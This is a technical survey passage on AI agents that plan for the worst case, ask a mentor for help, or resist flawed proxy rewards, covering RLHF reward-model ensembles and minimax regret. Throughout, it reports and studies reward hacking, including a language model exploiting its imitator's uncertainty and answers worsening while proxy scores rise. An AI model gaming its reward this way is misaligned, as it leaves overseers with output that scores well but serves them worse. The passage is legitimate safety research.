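Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent does consult a person, and the way it decides to do so explains why. If its plan for the worst of its most probable world models also decided when to ask, the agent would have the maxmin robot's problem. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the decision to a separate procedure:

1. The agent draws one world model at random from its posterior, and one model of how the mentor behaves.
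2. It works out how much reward the mentor would earn if both models were true.
3. It subtracts the worst-case value of its own plan, and hands the next action to the mentor if the difference exceeds a random positive number.

Values run from 0 to 1, and the random number can be uniform between 0 and 2. If the sampled mentor would earn 0.8 and the pessimistic plan guarantees 0.5, the agent defers with probability 15%. Because the random number can be very small, the agent has some chance of deferring whenever the mentor appears to do better than the plan. The agent also defers whenever its plan guarantees only 0.

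The agent is pessimistic when deciding how to act, but not when deciding whether to ask. It asks because a model drawn from an ordinary posterior sometimes predicts a good outcome. An agent with only a vacuous set of priors has no posterior to draw from, but an agent that does have one doesn't need a very good prior. A robot that gave "harmless" only a 1% chance would still draw it about once in a hundred tries.

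The guarantee against unprecedented events has an unusual proof. For any event E, such as driving onto lava, take the true world model and change it so that all rewards are zero for ever once E has happened. As long as E hasn't happened, this punishing copy predicts exactly what the true model predicts, so evidence can't reduce its probability relative to the true model's. If β, the share of the posterior that the agent takes seriously, is close enough to 1, the copy stays in the set. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers. The probability that it never causes E before the mentor does is at least

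1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the copy's prior probability divided by w.

The robot avoids lava because the prior gave some weight to a world where lava ruins everything. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 95% guarantee needs a β of 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter note that having the mentor act for a long time before the agent took over would raise w. It wouldn't raise c, because a mentor who avoids lava provides no evidence about what happens there. Even with w close to 1, β would have to be 0.99995.

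The agent's models must include both the true world and the mentor's true policy, and real rewards must never fall below some positive minimum. The guarantee for a given event also assumes that the event is simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The results on matching the mentor and needing less help apply in the long run, with no limit on how long either takes. The agent also requires far too much computation to run, except with very simple model classes.

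A highly pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor instead of just copying it. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever its level of pessimism β. It can do this safely because the mentor has already tried both actions, so neither is unprecedented.

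### Asking without rewards

The robot at the edge of the lava never observes its reward, so it can't use this agent's method directly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop rewards. Their agent tries only to act as a demonstrator would. It keeps the most probable models of the demonstrator, using the same posterior threshold α that Bengio and colleagues later used to filter harmful actions. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the agent asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability.

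For example, suppose the robot has two models of Alice:

| | Long route | Short route | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model of Alice | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Second model of Alice | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| What the robot does | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The robot would act as the models predict and never ask if they agreed, but it would always ask if one were sure of the long route and the other of the short one. Pessimism is enough to produce the questions here, without the agent having to expect good news, because the agent asks with whatever probability it is unwilling to give to an action.

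Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking falls to zero, and that an event that is very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. The demonstrator's policy has to be among the models, and α should be a few orders of magnitude below that policy's prior probability, which the builders have to estimate. In a small simulation, the agent started with about half a million models and learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever quit. The true demonstrator was one of the models, so the simulation didn't test what happens when that assumption fails.

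An ordinary Bayesian imitator handles doubt differently from one that asks, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes it a poor safeguard. Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalising it for straying from a base model that imitates people. In a new situation, a Bayesian imitator has to give some probability to actions that people would never take, because it can't rule them out. If it gives such an action a 1% probability, an agent that takes the action 1% of the time incurs no penalty. The paper proves that after a simple, unprecedented event, policies that earn nearly the maximum reward can stay close to the imitator, however safely the people behaved. When the researchers trained a language model this way, it exploited the imitator's doubt, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose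 using the imitator that asks instead, but nobody can yet compute it well enough to test the idea.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler rule for when to ask. The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks its mentor. It never observes rewards. The aim is to avoid catastrophe over the agent's lifetime nearly as well as the mentor would. This is demanding because the chances of surviving each step multiply, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand steps.

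### What builders have to add

Caution alone can leave a robot going around the terrain for ever without asking about it. To get it to ask, builders have to add something that gives it a reason not to act alone while a question is unanswered: regret for missed rewards, an occasional optimistic guess, disagreement between models of the designer, or distance from familiar cases. Any of these would prompt the robot to ask about lava before it had evidence either way. They also make its choice less sensitive to the prior. With a penalty of 1 for asking, a robot with any single prior from about 0.011 to 0.74 asks the same question. That range includes most of the priors that led robots to choose differently when they had only two routes.

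Asking also partly makes up for what the designer failed to foresee. Alice didn't think of lava when she wrote her reward function, but she will have an opinion about it once the robot shows it to her. But if the robot's classifier sorts every square into grass or dirt, as one did in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' harder tests, lava will look familiar and the robot won't ask. If it asks anyway, it may ask whether it can drive across dirt, and Alice will say yes.

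## Whether the set contains the true reward

If a robot's classifier labels lava as dirt, every reward function the robot considers gives lava and dirt the same score. The true reward isn't in its set, so planning for the worst reward in the set doesn't protect it from lava. The guarantees in earlier sections assume that the set contains the true reward, and most of the experiments ensured that it did. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, for example, the true reward always lay within the program's starting ranges, and the infra-Bayesian slot-machine agent only faced kinds of world that its designers had described to it.

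Other researchers have trained agents on a reward they knew to be flawed and then scored them on a different one. They report the agent's return under the true reward, its worst-case return over rewards in the set, and sometimes its worst-case return over rewards outside it. A policy can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Rewards that correlate with a proxy

A proxy reward is the reward function designers give an agent as a stand-in for what they want. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed judging a proxy by how well it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy that already works acceptably. They call it reward hacking when training on the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy.

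*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses this idea to define a set of every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, and a fixed mean and variance, over the reference policy's visits. Fixing the mean and variance gives the reward functions a common zero and unit.

The worst reward in the set has a simple formula. Rescale the proxy to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's visits, and call the result X. If the true reward R has the same mean and variance, then

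R = rX + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with X. The adversary chooses Z.

For each state and action, let L be how often a new policy visits it, divided by how often the reference policy does. The new policy's expected reward is E₀[LR], where E₀ is the average over the reference policy's visits, and its expected proxy reward is m = E₀[LX]. Now write

L = 1 + mX + D

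where D is the part of the change in behaviour that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The average of D² is χ² − m². Here χ² = E₀[L²] − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the two policies' visits differ. The adversary does the most harm by making Z proportional to −D, so the worst-case reward is

r m − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²)

The agent gets credit for proxy reward in proportion to r. It receives a penalty for departing from the reference policy, except to the extent that the departure follows the proxy. A copy of the reference policy scores 0. Laidlaw and colleagues' own method, ORPO, maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², without subtracting m².

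Suppose the reference policy divides its time equally between sand, grass and mud, and the rescaled proxy scores them at 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

| New policy | Proxy reward | Worst case, r = 0.9 | Worst case, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on sand | 1.22 | 0.79 | −0.16 |
| Two thirds on sand, one third on grass | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Same as the reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When r is 0.9, the best policy is to stay on sand. When r is 0.4, the best policy is to move the time spent on mud to sand and leave the time on grass unchanged, in case the designers really like grass.

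If the true reward is in the set, and the new policy goes only where the reference policy also goes, the new policy's advantage over the reference policy is at least its worst-case score. Every reward in the set has a correlation of exactly r with the proxy, so the set can contain the true reward for only one value of r. But for a policy that raises the proxy reward, the worst case improves as r rises, so the guarantee still holds if designers guess r too low and may fail if they guess too high.

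### Where the reference policy never goes

The mean, variance and correlation are averages over the reference policy's visits. If that policy never touches lava, they don't limit the reward for lava, so the worst case there is unbounded. An exact worst-case planner would reject any policy with a nonzero chance of touching lava.

This solves half of the designers' problem, because the set contains the true reward for lava, whatever it is. But the set also contains rewards that make a pot of gold a disaster, so the agent avoids everything new.

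Even rare visits by the reference policy make a large difference. Suppose it spends one step in a million on lava and the proxy gives lava an average score. With r at 0.4, a policy that spends all its time on lava has a worst case of about −917. A policy that copies the reference policy but spends one extra step in ten thousand on lava has a worst case of only about −0.09, which a modest gain elsewhere could outweigh. The designers' choice of reference policy also determines what counts as new.

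In the more complex tasks, the agent has to estimate L. The researchers train a second network to tell the two policies' steps apart and calculate the ratio from its output. If the output is infinite, they assume the reference policy never takes that step. ORPO's original code gave this network little training, and ORPO's policy in a traffic task spent about 0.04% of its time on such steps. More training halved that share, and the network detected no such steps for the worst-case planner. In two other tasks it detected none for any policy, and the researchers think it may be missing rare cases.

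An unbounded penalty would make all policies with even one new step look equally bad, so the researchers leave those steps out of their worst-case scores. For a tomato-watering task, they also report a score that assigns every new step a lowest possible reward. On that score, the worst-case planner beats the better-trained ORPO only if the lowest reward is below about −13,500. Somebody would have to decide whether a new step could be that bad, and they can't learn this from the reference policy's experience.

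### Five tasks with flawed proxies

The researchers trained on the proxy alone in five tasks. One involves a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | r |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic: merging self-driving cars onto a highway | rewards speed instead of short commutes | 0.3 |
| Pandemic: setting lockdown levels | omits political cost | 0.7 |
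| Glucose: giving insulin to a diabetic patient | measures expected cost, not health risk | 0.9 |
| Tomato: watering plants on a grid | adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler | 0.4 |
| Language model: answering prompts | uses a reward model with 70 million parameters, in place of one with 8 billion | 0.4 |

They compared their planner, Max-Min, with ORPO. In the results below, the reference policy's true reward is 0, and the worst cases leave out steps that policy never takes.

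| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-Min had a better worst case than ORPO in every task, often by a huge margin, but ORPO earned more true reward in three of the five. The second comparison may favour ORPO because its developers tuned it using the true reward. The researchers also tried a version of ORPO with a better-trained network in four of the tasks. That version never earned more true reward than Max-Min, but it had the best worst case in the tomato task, at −1.1.

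All the worst-case scores in the table are negative, although copying the reference policy would have scored 0. An exact planner would never score below 0, so either training stopped well short of the best policy or the estimates of L were poor. These scores give only a weak guarantee. For the traffic policy, it rules out only a true reward more than 268 below the reference policy's. The traffic policy in fact did 12.7 better than the reference policy, which is good evidence about that task but doesn't follow from the worst-case score.

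A second version, Linear Max-Min, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. This makes the set much smaller. The researchers tested what happens when the assumption is wrong by adding features of the true reward that were missing from the proxy, such as commute time and political cost.

| Worst case over weighted sums of features | Max-Min | Linear Max-Min |
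|---|---|---|
| Traffic, features of the proxy | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, features of the true reward | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic, features of the proxy | −1.11 | 0.65 |
| Pandemic, features of the true reward | −1.11 | −0.17 |

Linear Max-Min's worst case was above the reference policy's 0 over the rewards it had planned for, but fell below 0 when the set included other rewards. The worst case for Max-Min, the more general planner, did not fall, because it had never relied on the features. Linear Max-Min still had the better worst case in the pandemic task. It also earned more true reward than Max-Min in both tasks, 16.5 against 12.7 in traffic and 3.7 against 1.3 in the pandemic, even though its set was too small and Max-Min's allowed for almost any reward.

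### How the researchers chose r

The researchers trained Max-Min with nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, and scored each policy using the r it had trained with. They say they kept the policy with the best worst-case return. This is an odd way to choose a set, because a higher r usually gives a less hostile adversary, whether or not the proxy deserves the extra trust. In the glucose task, this method selected 0.9, the highest value they tried. In the tomato task, 0.2 had a better recorded worst case than the 0.4 they chose, though the policy trained with 0.4 took far fewer new steps.

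The choice matters a great deal for the true reward:

| Task | Values of r for which Max-Min beat the reference policy |
|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Glucose | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Tomato | 0.2 to 0.6 |

In the other 23 of the 36 combinations, Max-Min earned less true reward than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. It did so in all four tasks at r = 0.1, although low values of r should have been the safe choice. If the true reward's correlation is at least 0.1, an exact planner can do worse than the reference policy only by taking steps that policy never takes, so imperfect training probably explains part of the result.

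Designers could instead estimate r by scoring a sample of the reference policy's steps. If the scores for 100 steps have a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63, and cautious designers would use the lower end. The researchers also suggest minimising the largest regret across values of r. Neither method helps with lava, since there are no steps on lava to score.

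### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to score highly on the reward model. After enough training, the answers often get worse even as the scores keep rising.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether several reward models would do better than one. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to label the comparisons for five smaller ones, which differed only in their random seeds. In half of the tests, they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human judges often disagree that much. They tried three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the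 average minus a multiple of the variance.

In one set of tests, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked the one it rated highest. Choosing from more answers led to worse picks under the plain average when the labels were noisy, but not under either of the cautious rules. The ensembles improved the final quality of answers over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

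When the researchers trained the language model on the scores, the cautious rules reduced the decline but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the answers got worse.

The large reward model wasn't one of the five, so the true reward lay outside the set in these tests. Taking the lowest score can still protect the language model as long as at least one member, not necessarily the same one each time, doesn't overestimate the answer. This is a weaker requirement than having the true reward in the set, but it isn't met when every member overestimates the same answer.

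In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found mistakes that the members of an ensemble shared. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts that ensembles were more robust when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the last stage of training, but that even the more varied ensembles shared some failures. It also mentions a 2022 finding by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving that choosing new comparisons by an ensemble's uncertainty was no better than choosing them at random. An agent that asks its designers only when its models disagree may therefore choose its questions no better than at random.

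Suppose each of K members misjudges an answer by a shared amount b plus an independent error with variance σ². The average of their scores then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/K

Adding members reduces only the second term. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough, and works out how fast the average of an ensemble converges. That explains why averaging helps against independent errors. But the paper measures closeness on average over the original model's answers, so a proxy could count as close and still be badly wrong about answers that model almost never gives.

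Taking the lowest score helps a little more. If the independent errors are normally distributed, the lowest of five errors is on average 1.16 standard deviations below zero, which cancels a shared overestimate only up to that size.

### Newer methods for language models

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules for combining scores are closely related. They let an adversary change the probabilities of the possible rewards for an answer, but charge it β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The worst case is

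−β log E[exp(−reward/β)]

When β is very large, the adversary changes almost nothing and the result is close to the average. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. In between, if the rewards are normally distributed, the result is exactly the average minus σ²/(2β), where σ² is the variance.

Suppose eight members of an ensemble score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1.

| β | Exact worst case | Average minus variance/2β |
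|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a score far below that of any member. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default, because small ensembles give poor estimates of anything more detailed than the variance. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% with five members. They suggest reusing the β that sets the penalty for drifting from the original model, which avoids adding another parameter, though β must still be chosen. They ran no experiments. If all ten members wrongly scored the answer at 1, the variance would be zero, and every rule would give it a score of 1 for every β.

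Another approach is to lower the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar, whether or not the reward models agree about it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts a method designed to make agents explore. One network learns to copy the outputs of another network with fixed, random weights, and its errors tend to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. The original method steers the agent toward inputs with large errors, but the paper uses the errors to penalize answers instead. It proves that this improves the choice of the best of several answers, in a setting that it describes as deliberately simplified and not a realistic model of language. The penalty could guard against a mistake that all the reward models share, if the answer is also unfamiliar. As with the correlated proxies, the drawback is a bias against good answers of a new kind.

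Caution in one stage of training may not last into the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models that learn first from a fixed set of data and then from their own attempts. It finds that a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy in the first stage can increase reward hacking in the second, when the model's attempts lead it to answers unlike those the reward models learned from. Developers often assume the opposite, that a stronger penalty makes the second stage safer.

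*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* also tests an ensemble of five reward models in its language-model task. On the original scale, the true score was 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.12 for the ensemble, 16.32 for Max-Min and 16.51 for ORPO. The ensemble got the highest proxy score of the four, but it improved the true score less than Max-Min or ORPO did. It averaged the five models' scores, so this result isn't evidence against taking the lowest score.

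In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and colleagues apply worst-case training to the safety of a language model. Their set is a ball around an estimated utility function, with a radius the designers choose. They report that training converges as their theory predicts, but this doesn't show whether the true utility function was in the set.

### Mazes chosen for high regret

Researchers have run training experiments with minimax regret on goal misgeneralisation, a failure in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. For example, suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner then earn almost the same reward in training.

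*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can fail to distinguish a mouse that seeks the cheese from one that always goes to the corner. If the cheese is outside the corner in only 1% of the mazes, and returns run from 0 to 1, the mouse that goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return can therefore end with the wrong goal. An adversary that picks the mazes with the highest regret will keep picking those with the cheese outside the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret is also within ε of the best average return on any mixture of the available mazes.

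They tested this in three grid worlds. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and training mazes usually have more chests than keys, so a mouse may learn to value keys for their own sake. The researchers varied the share of training mazes that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, then tested the mouse only on mazes of that kind.

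With mazes drawn at random, the mouse learned the right goal only when that share reached about 10% in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. The regret-based methods did better in most cases. In the corner world, all of them worked with a share of 1%. The most advanced one made small edits to high-regret mazes and used the exact best return for each maze. It was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. With a share of zero, it could succeed only if its edits could produce the missing kind of maze.

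In practice, nobody knows the exact best return. When the same method had to estimate the best return from the highest return the mouse had achieved, it did worse in the key world than training on random mazes. The mouse rarely did well by chance in the mazes with few chests, so the method underestimated the mouse's regret there and selected the wrong mazes.

The adversary's focus on the largest regret can also hold back learning. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that some regret may be unavoidable, for instance if the agent has to guess which of two doors hides a prize. Once no maze has higher regret than this, the adversary keeps choosing mazes in which the agent can't improve, even if it could still improve in others. The paper proposes a refinement that continues training the agent in the other mazes, and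 shows that the agent keeps learning after the standard method stalls.

When planning for the lowest return instead of the highest regret, the adversary can choose mazes that can't be solved, if there are any, and the mouse then learns nothing about cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that planning for the lowest return can also produce the wrong goal.

All these results come from sets of mazes. The researchers reliably rewarded the mouse for reaching the cheese in every maze, including the rare ones, but they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in rare cases. If Alice's reward function, for example, happened to score lava higher than the target, an agent that avoided lava would have high regret, and the adversary would pick mazes full of lava until the agent learned to drive into it.
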